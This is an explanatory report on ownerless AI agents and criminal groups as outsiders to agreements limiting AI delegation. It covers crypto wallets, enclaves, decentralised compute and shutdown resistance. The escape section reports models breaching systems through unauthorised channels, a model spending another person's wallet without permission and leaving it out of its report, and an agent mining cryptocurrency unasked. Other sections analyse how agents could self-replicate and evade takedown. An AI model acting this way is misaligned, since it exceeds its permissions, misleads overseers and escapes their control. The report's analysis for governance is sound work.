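# Ownerless AI Agents and Criminal Networks Outside AI Agreements

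## Why some actors cannot be party to an agreement

Delegation means handing over economic work or decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a bank might let a model approve loans, or a publisher might let one compile the news. Governments and companies can agree to limit delegation through a treaty, a law or an industry pact, but such an agreement binds only its parties, not everyone who has access to AI.

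Criminal organisations and ownerless AI agents in particular fall outside AI agreements. Criminal organisations use AI and have no more reason to respect a limit on delegation than to respect other laws. Ownerless AI agents are running programs that pay for their own computing and have no identifiable person or organisation that controls and answers for them. They are still mostly hypothetical. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider self-supporting agents possible in the near term but acknowledge that no fully independent one exists yet.

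Proposals for AI agreements already have to account for outsiders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and seek assurance that neither they "nor anyone else" is moving towards AI far more capable than people. The draft covers building powerful models rather than delegation, but assurance about "anyone else" is hard to get in either case.

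### The basic terms

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. The agent's model receives a goal, picks an action such as opening a web page or running code, gets the result as new input, and picks the next action.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives a paid newsletter as an example of a modest business that such software could run. The software collects articles from the web, sorts them by topic, emails them to subscribers and takes their fees. Suppose an AI agent runs this newsletter and also pays the monthly bill for its own server.

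A person running the business would open a bank account, and the bank would ask who she is. A wallet, which is a cryptocurrency account, involves no such check. Whoever holds its secret key, a string of characters that authorises payments, controls the money in it, and the holder can be a program. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that anyone can look up the amounts and addresses in most cryptocurrency transactions, but the addresses carry no names. No bank can reverse a mistaken cryptocurrency payment. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone 100 dollars' worth of a cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars.

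Most cryptocurrencies vary too much in price for a monthly subscription, so the newsletter agent would probably charge in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. The company that issues the stablecoin could usually block the agent's address and freeze the coins there. Even so, Marino and Juels note that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold identical copies of. It runs as written, and in most cases even its author cannot change or delete it. The newsletter agent could use one to collect payments. Subscribers would send coins to the contract, which would record the subscription and forward the coins to the agent's wallet.

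None of this makes an agent ownerless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, disputes the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since software can also use conventional financial services and whoever administers the server can still switch the agent off. Secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a processor, and decentralised compute networks, in which many independent owners rent out machines, can weaken the administrator's control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a person holds the owner keys, sets the agent's objective and takes the surplus. The newsletter agent would start out with such an owner and become ownerless when nobody could any longer establish who that person is. Fagan sees no reason why the newsletter should stop then, because the software would go on sending out issues and making payments.

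### What an agreement needs from its parties

Textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980; first published 1960) explains why a corporation would want this right. People lend money to a firm or sign contracts with it because a court can make the firm pay if it breaks its word. The right to be sued is in effect the power to make a promise, and a bargain requires promises whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat.

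A limit on delegating work to AI agents leaves an incentive to break it. If every other publisher in a country keeps its human editors, a publisher that quietly replaces its own with an agent saves their salaries. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues more generally that competition pushes even well-meaning actors to neglect the risks of AI, which is why rules may need enforcement. Three requirements for a workable promise follow from Schelling's examples, though he doesn't list them himself.

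An actor can be party to an agreement only if somebody can accept the terms and that acceptance binds the actor's later conduct. Willingness is not enough. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise silence in return. The bargain fails because the prisoner has no way to bind himself to that promise.

An actor can be party to an agreement only if the other parties can observe its conduct. Someone who buys votes cannot see how each person votes, so he may have to pay according to who wins the election, which is a poor measure of how any one voter behaved. AI policy calls this the problem of verification, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules. Delegation to AI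 is hard to verify because a letter refusing a loan looks the same whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The parties would probably have to settle on something easier to count, such as computing capacity or staff. If a party turns inspectors away, the others can treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. They can infer much less from the silence of an outsider, which never promised to admit inspectors.

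A party must also have something to lose. Schelling's example is a contractor who has no assets to pay damages, in a country that does not imprison debtors. Customers may refuse to deal with him, or at least will not offer him the same terms. The stake need not be money. In Schelling's account, many agreements hold because a cheat would forfeit future agreements worth more than the gain from cheating now. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scenario that relies on such a stake. States add features to their AI chips that let them prove compliance with common rules, but the chips do not enforce those rules. A state that breaks them has to expect retaliation, and probably that the others will stop complying too.

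### How a treaty reaches people who did not sign it

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a third state. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and Article 35 requires a third state to accept any obligations expressly and in writing. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a chapter in a scholarly commentary on the convention, traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states and adds that it is not absolute. The convention itself contains one qualification in Article 38, which allows a treaty rule to bind third states if it becomes international custom.

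These articles concern states. A criminal group cannot become a party to an ordinary treaty at all, and neither can a company or a newsletter agent. International law holds individuals directly responsible for a few grave crimes, such as genocide. Otherwise a treaty normally reaches private actors only through the state that has jurisdiction over them. The state signs, turns the treaty into domestic law, and applies that law to its citizens, to people on its territory and to companies registered there. (An industry pact has a shorter reach still, since it binds only the firms that join.)

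At the end of this chain, a court needs a defendant, and software cannot be one. Qu and colleagues explain that the law attributes liability to whoever developed, deployed or operated the system. They cite a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 let a product liability suit go ahead against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. If a publisher ran the newsletter agent in breach of a limit on delegation, the state would fine the publisher, but if nobody can identify a publisher, the law still applies and there is nobody to fine. A treaty can oblige states to police private conduct, but a state can pass that duty on only to somebody it can find.

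### Three outsiders compared

| | Consent | Observation | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that refuses to sign | Possible at any time | Partial | Trade, alliances, the restraint of other states |
| Criminal group | Members can promise, but nobody can rely on it | Poor, because members hide | Members' liberty and money |
| Ownerless agent | Nobody can accept on its behalf | Payments often visible, identity rarely | A wallet balance and a server |

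A state outside an agreement has chosen to stay out. Its government can negotiate terms for joining or give way to pressure, and once it has signed, it has the authority to carry out what it promised. The draft superintelligence agreement allows states to join later, with a governing council that starts with the United States and China and can admit other states that have power over AI development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also considers well-resourced states the main threat to a treaty. It recommends measures that make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. These measures suit an opponent with a large programme to slow down, but the newsletter agent does no training and rents a model that somebody else has already trained.

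The people in a criminal group can make promises, but no court will enforce a promise about how to run an illegal business, and the members cannot open their books to inspectors without giving evidence to prosecutors. The threat of arrest and confiscation may make them more careful or drive some of them out of the trade. It is unlikely to make them respect a limit on delegation, because a fraudster who already risks years in prison has little to fear from an additional penalty for using an AI agent. Governments can therefore fight the group and sometimes deter its members, but they cannot count on its compliance.

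An ownerless agent's language model will readily produce a sentence accepting the terms of an agreement, but the sentence binds nobody. Whoever holds the agent's key or can change its instructions may make it act otherwise the next day, and a copy on another server may have no record of the promise. The agent is also hard to monitor. An investigator can watch subscription money arrive at the newsletter's address without learning who is behind it, and Marino and Juels warn that it may be hard to tell an agent's transactions from a human being's. An agent that looks ownerless may have a hidden owner who still controls it or profits from it. In that case there is a person to arrest, but investigators have to find them first.

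A truly ownerless agent can lose only its funds and its server. Marino and Juels argue that if an agent operates under a pseudonym or itself runs on a decentralised network, there may be no way in principle to identify or disable it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, however, notes that today's agents mostly run on servers that an administrator can shut down. The disagreement is largely about where the agent runs. The survey is right about a newsletter on an ordinary rented server, because even if there is nobody to arrest, the machine can be switched off once somebody has located it.

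Switching an agent off is different from deterring it. A threat works on someone who understands it and would rather avoid the loss. An agent instructed to maximise its income might well change its methods after a few frozen payments, but it would be adjusting to a cost, as it would to a price rise, rather than following a rule. Schelling observes that being unable to make an enforceable promise can even protect a person from threats. A secret ballot, for example, makes it harder for voters to sell their votes but also protects them from coercion. An ownerless agent is similarly protected because it has no owner to put pressure on.

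### How much an agreement can leave outside

An agreement can work without covering everyone. Tax systems survive some evasion, and a limit on delegation could survive some newsletters of unknown ownership. The danger is that outsiders change the parties' own calculations about whether to comply. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with a 1969 magazine report on ice hockey players who went without helmets even after one of them had suffered a severe head injury. Many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and the magazine expected helmets to spread only through fear or a rule requiring them. Such a rule removes the disadvantage because opponents have to wear helmets too, but it would remove much less of it if some opponents were beyond the referee's control.

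A simple condition makes the point more exact. Let *s* be the share of a market that outsiders serve. Complying costs a party *c*(*s*), in savings forgone and in customers lost to outsiders. Against this stands *v*(*s*), the value to the party of the restraint that others still show and might abandon if it cheated, and *p*, the penalty it can expect for cheating. The party has reason to comply as long as

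*v*(*s*) + *p* ≥ *c*(*s*).

As *s* grows, more customers leave and *c* rises, while *v* falls because there is less restraint left to preserve. At some share the two sides are equal, and beyond it compliance is a losing strategy. One ownerless newsletter takes a handful of readers from publishers with human editors, and no publisher would break the law over that. If ownerless newsletters served half the market at a tenth of the price, law-abiding publishers would start to close, and the rest would have good reason to delegate in secret or lobby for repeal. A higher penalty raises the share at which compliance stops being worthwhile, but only for parties courts can reach, and it does not bring back lost customers.

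Fagan gives a similar example from taxation, imagining an automated tax-filing service whose ownership has become obscure, so its income may go untaxed. The service can then undercut its competitors, and over time services with a traceable owner decline, especially if customers do not care which kind they use.

Cartels, groups of firms that agree to fix prices or restrict output, provide some evidence on how agreements fare against outsiders. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) found that cheating occasionally breaks up cartels, but that entry by other firms and the need to adjust the agreement to changing conditions are bigger challenges. In a study of 72 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990, they count the entry or growth of outsiders among the three main problems a cartel has to solve. Dick, Marquez and Suslow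 each found, in separate studies, that cartels lasted longer when their members held a larger share of the market. A limit on delegation would invite entry by keeping its parties' costs high, as a cartel does by raising its members' prices. The comparison with AI is imperfect, however, because most modern cartels are illegal and cannot call the police when an outsider undercuts them, whereas a government that has signed an agreement can.

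Expectations matter as well as numbers. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) models a situation in which each actor's risk depends on the precautions of all the others, and all may invest too little because they expect the others to do the same. The paper also shows when a small group can tip the rest towards the better outcome by changing its behaviour. Expectations can also tip actors towards the worse outcome. Publishers who believe that ownerless competitors are about to take over their market may stop complying well before those competitors have taken much of it, even if the belief is wrong.

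## How an AI agent comes to have no owner

Fagan accepts that programs can create other programs, but he points out that every such chain starts with a human programmer, because nobody has ever seen software appear by itself. An agent becomes ownerless when that chain breaks, and only looks ownerless when somebody hides the chain. Fagan attributes the loss to carelessness, deliberate obfuscation or behaviour that nobody planned. These causes cover five routes: an owner may release an agent on purpose, an owner may abandon it, another agent may create it, it may escape its developer's control, or its owner may only pretend to have let it go.

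The evidence for these routes is uneven, partly because developers like to advertise their agents as independent. To help test such a claim, an investigator can ask who holds the keys to the agent's wallet, who pays for its computing, and who could stop it or change its instructions. Anyone who holds the keys or can change the instructions controls the agent, even if its developer calls it independent, and anyone who pays for its computing can usually stop it by not paying.

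### Deliberate release

Qu and colleagues call it "launch-and-detach" when a developer starts an agent and then gives up control of it. They place this at the last of four stages of independence, when an agent can already pay its own costs, copy itself to new machines and revise its own code. In the purest version, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything it earns, so the developer receives no income from it.

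It is not obvious why a developer would release an agent and stop taking its profits. Qu and colleagues offer a commercial reason. Platforms suspend accounts and change their rules, so an agent that depends less on any single platform may earn more in the long run. But this explains only why a developer would want a robust agent, not why he would give up the profits. Their other reason fits better, which is that some developers may release an agent as an open-ended experiment, in the spirit of early Bitcoin. It may then be hard to establish who built it.

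For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) studied developers' motives by interviewing eight people who had deployed agents on blockchains and in secure enclaves, and by analysing eight recorded talks and panels from a 2025 industry summit. The main motive was distrust of other people. Investors who hand money to an agent worry that its creator will sell everything and disappear, and one developer explained that they feel safer when only the agent holds the keys. Others valued secure enclaves because these can prove that nobody has tampered with the program, or distrusted companies that concentrate power. These developers see giving up control as a selling point. The sample is small, and three of the eight interviewees worked for providers of decentralised infrastructure, which have an interest in promoting the idea.

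The interviewees had given up less control than the word "sovereign" suggests. One developer said that his agent ran entirely in a secure enclave and that he could not get into its email or Twitter account. But he also said that one key holder, several acting together or the voting members of an online organisation could authorise updates, and so change what the agent does. Another interviewee said that the AI models and the platforms where agents interact are mostly centralised, and a third said that most agents collapse when they lose their data or their access to outside software. A developer whose agent had become associated with someone else's coin still considered his team legally responsible, because it controlled whether the agent ran. Hu and colleagues write of thousands of such agents in use, but their interviews give little reason to think that many had left human control.

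Developers who do want to keep an off switch face a dilemma. One interviewee said it is very difficult to have one inside a secure enclave unless someone deliberately builds it in. Hu and colleagues add that building one in defeats the purpose, because investors must then trust whoever can use it.

#### Truth Terminal

The best-known agent of this kind is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a Twitter account and a wallet. The artist Andy Ayrey created it as a performance art experiment, and it debuted in June 2024. Hu and colleagues report that it asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Its fans then launched a coin called GOAT, which speculators at one point valued at a billion dollars, and the agent came to hold tokens worth millions.

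Hu and colleagues describe Truth Terminal as managing its account and wallet independently. But they also report that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the agent's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. They take the plan as a sign of how ungovernable such an agent might become. It could equally suggest that Ayrey controlled the assets or had some way to get control of them, since he could not otherwise have put them into a trust. The money came from one rich admirer and from speculators, not from customers buying a service. Twitter could have suspended the account on which the agent's fame depended. Truth Terminal also had a publicly known creator who was looking for a way to tie it more closely to people, and Qu and colleagues count it as only a partial case of self-sovereignty.

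#### Conway

In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen went further, announcing on the social network X that he had built the first AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and copies itself without human intervention. His product, Conway Terminal, was meant to let agents act in the world without a person's permission and pay through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Wen argued that AI is now intelligent enough and lacks only permission to act, because the internet was designed for human users.

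Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected publicly. According to Cryptoast's French report *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, he thought that putting more distance between people and AI systems was bad for the world. He believes Ethereum exists to free people, and he saw no benefit in creating something else that acts freely while people's situation stays the same or gets worse. He also disputed the claim of sovereignty, because the AI models come from highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

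As Buterin's second objection implies, a company that rents its model to such an agent can stop it by closing the account, however much money the agent has in its wallet. An agent could avoid this particular dependence by using a model that anyone can download and run. Whichever model an agent uses, a developer's announcement is weak evidence that it has paid all its own bills for any length of time, and Wen had an obvious interest in making the claim.

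### Abandonment

An agent can also lose its owner without anyone intending it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, by Botao Amber Hu and Fangting, considers an owner who dies, one who loses the secret key, and an online organisation whose members gradually lose interest. If the agent has its own key, it can go on spending after the owner loses theirs, and the owner can no longer give it orders or recover the money. The blockchain does not record the loss of an owner, so a dead owner's wallet looks the same as that of an owner who is temporarily inactive.

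If subscriptions no longer covered the newsletter agent's costs, it would stop. Hu and Fangting would consider it bankrupt rather than dead, since anybody could revive it years later by sending money to its wallet. While it ran, nobody would supervise it. An owner would notice if it started to print invented stories or sell its readers' addresses, and would correct it. Without an owner, small changes would accumulate as the agent added to its memory and switched to newer models, and the methods that lasted would be those that brought in money. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feral", like domestic animals that have established themselves in the wild.

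Their paper is speculative design, a method that uses invented objects to think through a possible future. It centers on a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. They used language models to help work out attacks on the standard and responses to those attacks. None of this is evidence that feral agents exist, and they write that a single immortal agent without a deployer would be enough to make the category real.

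A companion work, *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), considers agents designed to outlive the people they act for. It is also speculative, but it claims as fact that an agent can already buy the use of an AI model with cryptocurrency, without opening an account. It cites the Spore.fun experiment as a case in which no human could stop the agents. That is hard to reconcile with what a developer told Hu and colleagues about a built-in switch that shut down any Spore.fun agent whose coin lost too much value for two weeks.

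Abandonment is probably the easiest route to imagine, since owners die or lose their passwords. For now, most abandoned agents are probably switched off eventually, because an agent on an ordinary rented server depends on somebody's bank card. When the card expires or the heirs close the account, the hosting company stops the machine. Only an agent that already pays for its server from its own wallet could keep running for long without an owner.

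### Creation by another agent

The economist Tyler Cowen, whose argument Fagan discusses, observes that AI agents can create new agents that nobody asked for. Suppose the newsletter agent sets up a second agent to write about sport, and the second agent collects its own subscriptions. Cowen suggests that nobody owns the second agent, because the first agent's owner never asked for it.

Fagan disagrees. He imagines a corporation that writes a program in 2025, and that program produces another a hundred years later. If the corporation still exists, it makes sense to treat the new program as its property. If the corporation has dissolved and nobody can trace the program to it, the program has no owner. On this view, a new agent becomes ownerless when the people further up the chain have gone or nobody can trace it back to them, not merely because a machine created it. Qu and colleagues warn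 that tracing becomes harder as copies multiply and change their strategies, since their behaviour may come to look very different from the original design.

The flow of money also shows whether a developer has really let go. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent's copies:

- All copies share a wallet that the developer set up. The developer profits from them and can stop them by withdrawing the funds.
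- Each copy keeps a private wallet for its running costs, and once the balance passes a set level it transfers part of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with the developer.
- Each copy has a wallet of its own and keeps all its revenue, which leaves the developer with neither control nor income.

Only the last arrangement produces an ownerless agent. Whether an agent can make working copies of itself is a separate, technical question. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers the skills an agent would need to do this. On 15 of 20 groups of tasks, the best of seven models from 2025 or earlier had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But the institute tested the skills separately, partly on simulated services, and does not claim that a model that passed every test could replicate itself under real conditions.

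### Escape from a developer

Several laboratory incidents that came to light in 2026 show AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. The most serious began during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under evaluation were responsible for a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In a later summary, OpenAI wrote that the models, running with reduced safeguards, had communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to the internet and other organisations' systems. None of these actions was part of their assigned tasks.

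Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, well before the breach, and several other signs that the company missed. OpenAI halted the evaluations after it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. For a time nobody was exercising control, but OpenAI could still stop the tests, and there was little doubt that it was responsible for them.

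In the second incident, on 26 June, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a trading app on a test version of Ethereum, where developers try out programs with coins that have no market value. Publishing the program required a small fee in these coins. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), OpenAI had given the model no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any wallet it might find. The model paid the fee from another person's wallet anyway. According to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, the model's recorded reasoning included the question of whether this was ethical and the conclusion that it was acceptable because the coins were worthless and effectively abandoned.

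The model left the payment out of its final report. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, writes that OpenAI discovered the payment only on 25 September, while auditing earlier runs, and published its account in October. OpenAI thought the main risk was that the model had relied on its own judgement about harm instead of the owner's permission. The sum was trivial, but an agent that reasons this way on the main Ethereum network would be taking real money. The model still spent the coins on the task OpenAI had set, rather than on computing for itself.

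In an earlier case, an agent came closer to earning money. ROME, an experimental agent from researchers at a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, began mining cryptocurrency without being told to, on processors set aside for its training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity, and that the researchers explained it as a side effect of training by reward. Any coins the agent mined came at its developer's expense.

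No agent in these incidents kept itself running on its own money after its developer had intervened, and there is no publicly documented case of this elsewhere. But the public record is probably incomplete. OpenAI took three months to notice the wallet payment, and Fortune (2026) pointed out in September that no American law required the company to disclose such incidents.

An agent that escaped by copying itself to machines beyond its developer's reach would also differ from an abandoned one. The developer would have lost control of it, but investigators might still trace it to a company with assets. People harmed by the agent could then sue that company, although winning the case would not shut the agent down.

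### Hidden owners

A developer may also renounce an agent in public and keep profiting from it in private. Cowen, quoted by Fagan, asks why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes when they could program it to serve them, "renounce ownership, and enjoy its services tax-free". Fagan thinks this is not yet a significant problem, since owners today usually identify themselves and take their profits openly, but he expects that anonymous payments could change that. A publisher could escape a limit on delegation in the same way, by announcing that the newsletter agent no longer belonged to anybody and having the surplus sent to a wallet under another name.

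Hidden ownership will probably be more common than true release, because it lets the developer keep earning from the agent. For the same reason, Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear earlier than fully independent wallets. A robust agent that still sends its developer part of its income offers almost everything a profit-seeking developer could want from launch-and-detach. Direct evidence of hidden ownership is scarcer, probably because people take care to hide it.

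Official records may also fail to show who, if anyone, owns an agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes someone who hides an owner's death, so that the register still names the dead person while the proceeds go to whoever now holds the keys. It also describes the opposite deception, in which an agent acquires a fictitious human owner whose papers are all in order. Both cases are fiction, but they show why an investigator would need to find out where the money goes rather than rely on the name in the register. On a public blockchain, the investigator could at least see whether many agents send part of their income to the same address.

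## The services that keep an agent running

An agent's outgoing payments show what it depends on. To send out an issue, the newsletter agent needs a wallet, a way to pay, a model to sort the articles and a machine to run on. It may also use a secure enclave, or rent its machine through a decentralised compute network. How hard the agent is to stop depends on who supplies each service and whether it could find another supplier.

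### Wallet and payments

To make a payment, the agent's wallet software uses the secret key to sign a transaction that states the amount and the recipient's address. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and record the transfer. No company operates the wallet, and Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a wallet under the blockchain's own rules. Many independent operators run the blockchain's computers, so payments continue if one of them stops, but an outage of the whole chain would halt payments until it recovered. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other blockchains have had several.

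The money in the wallet is more vulnerable. Circle and Tether, which issue the stablecoins USDC and USDT, freeze coins when sanctions authorities ask them to. Anyone who copies the secret key from the agent's server can also spend the money.

The payment protocol x402, which Conway's agents were meant to use, lets an agent pay sellers on the web from its wallet. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code the web's designers included in the hope that browsers would one day pay for pages automatically. When an agent requests something, the seller's server replies with this code and a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and delivers what the agent requested. Some sellers use an intermediary to check payments, but sellers can also do this themselves, so the protocol has no single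 operator whose closure would end it. Any seller can still refuse an agent's payment.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that earlier schemes for tiny payments failed because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, whereas software can apply a spending rule instantly. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites, already lets site owners charge AI programs for each page they collect. The newsletter agent might have to pay these charges because it relies on other people's articles.

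### The model and the machine

Inference means running a trained model, which takes in text, such as an article and a request to name its topic, and produces text in response. Most agents buy inference from a company that runs the model on its own servers or passes requests to others that do. Qu and colleagues name two services that accept cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. If the supplier closes the agent's account, the agent's program may keep running, but it cannot choose its next action until it finds another model.

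An agent that runs a downloadable model can't be cut off by an inference supplier, but it needs a much more powerful machine. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), can run on 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which are expensive to rent. A far smaller model would probably be good enough to sort articles by topic.

For a fee, a hosting company provides an internet-connected machine to run the agent's program. If the company switches the machine off, the agent stops, however much money it has. The money stays on the blockchain, but the agent can spend it again only if a copy of its program and key exists elsewhere. Hosting companies also commonly require an account in somebody's name, which an agent without an owner cannot honestly provide.

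### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

The administrator of an ordinary server can read its memory, find the agent's key and empty the wallet. A secure enclave is meant to prevent this. It takes in a program and encrypted data and returns results, and the machine's owner can neither see nor alter the computation. Intel, AMD and others make processors with this protection, and Nvidia has extended it to the graphics processors that run AI models. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, mentions an agent called tee_hee_he that kept the keys to its wallet and online account in an enclave, so that even its developers could not use them during the experiment.

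Outsiders cannot look into the enclave either, so they need some other way to tell what is running there. Remote attestation provides it in four steps:

1. The developer publishes the program. Anyone can calculate its hash, a short string of characters that comes out differently if the program changes at all.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates the hash of the code it has actually loaded.
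3. The processor signs this hash with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. A subscriber or investor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

If the hashes match, the enclave is running the published code. An investigator can then read that code to see whether it offers any way to update the agent or withdraw its money. If it doesn't, the developer's claim to have given up control is much more believable. Attestation does not show who owns the addresses that receive the agent's profits, and it does not cover the answers of a commercial model that the agent consults outside the enclave.

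The proof is also of little use when the code is secret, since the hash then shows only that some unknown program is running unaltered. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* discusses a remedy in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the secret code and publishes its verdict with the code's hash. It is not known whether a developer could write code that fools the model. All of this assumes that the manufacturer built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its key, and that nobody has found a flaw in the hardware.

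An enclave protects an agent from tampering, but the machine's owner can still turn the machine off. If the key to the agent's money exists only in that enclave and the agent has no backup, nobody can access the money once the machine is off.

### Decentralised compute networks

On a decentralised compute network, the agent submits a job and a payment, smart contracts match the job with a machine, and the machine's owner earns cryptocurrency for running the job. Examples include io.net, Render and Phala, which combines rented machines with secure enclaves. If one owner withdraws, the agent can move to another machine, provided it has stored its program and memory elsewhere. The agent would be in more serious trouble if the network's currency collapsed and most owners left.

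Such networks suit inference better than training. Training a large model requires constant, fast communication between thousands of processors, which is difficult when they are scattered around the world. Inference needs far fewer processors and less communication. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* considers the networks especially promising for inference that can wait, such as summarising documents. Compiling a newsletter is work of this kind. The largest model the paper identifies as being trained on such a network has about 72 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as DeepSeek-R1. An agent could therefore run on a decentralised network and still rely on a model trained in a company's data centre, although the company could not recall a copy the agent had already downloaded.

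Price is harder to judge. The networks advertise low hourly prices for processors, but slow connections can make the finished job more expensive, and owners may exaggerate what their machines can do. The survey found too few independent measurements to predict when a job would cost less on these networks than with an ordinary cloud company.

Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Sovereign Agents* that an owner whose machine runs a job in an enclave cannot know what the job is. They conclude that a regulator could not usefully order anyone at this layer to stop a particular agent. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the owner can end any job on the machine but cannot tell the newsletter agent from a harmless customer. An investigator who traced the agent to that machine could identify it for the owner, though the agent might have moved by the time the order arrived.

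### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels according to how much they can do without people.

At level 1, an agent can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor provides its accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its passwords.

At level 2, the agent controls its own money and earns at least as much as it costs to run. It still runs on one machine or depends on an account that requires somebody's identity. Shutting down that machine stops the agent, however much money it has. The newsletter agent is at level 2 if it runs on an ordinary rented server and covers its costs.

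A level 3 agent can replace its machine. It rents a new one, transfers its keys, instructions and memory, and resumes work there without human help. Shutting down one copy no longer ends the operation. Qu and colleagues express the condition for survival as

*λ*<sub>spawn</sub> > *λ*<sub>takedown</sub>,

where *λ*<sub>spawn</sub> is the rate at which new copies start and *λ*<sub>takedown</sub> the rate at which somebody removes them. If hosting companies find and close five copies a week while the agent starts only three, it will eventually run out of copies. Something that hits all copies at once would work faster, such as a freeze on a wallet they share or a change in a platform's rules that ends their only source of income.

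At level 4, the agent can also respond to such changes. It monitors its profits, failures and bans, then proposes and tests a change to its own methods or code. It puts the change into use and reverses it if the results get worse. Qu and colleagues name nothing that would stop an agent at this level. They argue that control by cloud companies and governments would make such agents rarer but could not prevent them entirely, because an agent can spread across several providers and countries.

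Their case for level 4 assumes that self-modification works reliably and that an agent can always find another supplier. They acknowledge that self-modification is not yet reliable, since an agent that rewrites its memory or instructions may lose abilities it had before. An adaptable agent can switch from a hosting company that has banned it to one that has not, but it still needs a machine, a model and someone willing to take its money. Rules imposed on providers could considerably reduce an agent's choice of suppliers.

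### Resistance to shutdown as a matter of degree

The four levels describe what an agent can do. Hu and Rong look instead at what it runs on and who could stop it. They coin the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly those underlying systems resist shutdown by any single party. On their account, a clever agent on an ordinary cloud server has little of it, because the cloud company can turn the server off. A simple smart contract that follows fixed rules on a large blockchain has a lot, although it can do almost nothing by itself.

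They divide the infrastructure into six layers: cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the decentralised compute network, the enclave, and the agent itself. Hardness increases when many independent machines do the work, when only the agent holds its keys, when nobody can alter the code after release, and when the agent has enough money to survive losing a provider. It also increases when changing the system's rules requires many participants to agree.

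Hu and Rong write that an agent inherits protection from every layer but remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them. That vulnerability deserves more weight than they give it. Suppose an agent needs a model, a machine and a way to pay, and each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it off in a given month. With one supplier for each service, the agent's chance of getting through the month is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. With two independent suppliers for each, it loses a service only if both cut it off, and its chance rises to about 97 per cent. With two machines and two ways to pay but only one source for its model, its chance is 88 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the model, so a third machine would hardly help.

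The calculation assumes that suppliers decide independently, but a single law, or a flaw in a type of processor they all use, could remove every supplier of a service at once.

In Hu and Rong's examples, some parts of an agent resist outside control more than others. Truth Terminal's wallet was much harder to reach than its Twitter account. Freysa, an experimental agent, controlled a prize fund, and people competed to talk it into paying out. They could change its decisions about the money only by persuading it, but its independence was limited to the fund. Hu and Rong rank the agents of Spore.fun, which keep their keys in enclaves on Phala's network, close to the maximum, and state that even the developers cannot terminate them. The hardware may have kept the developers out, but the code still contained a switch to shut down agents whose coins were failing.

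### Whether any agent is unstoppable

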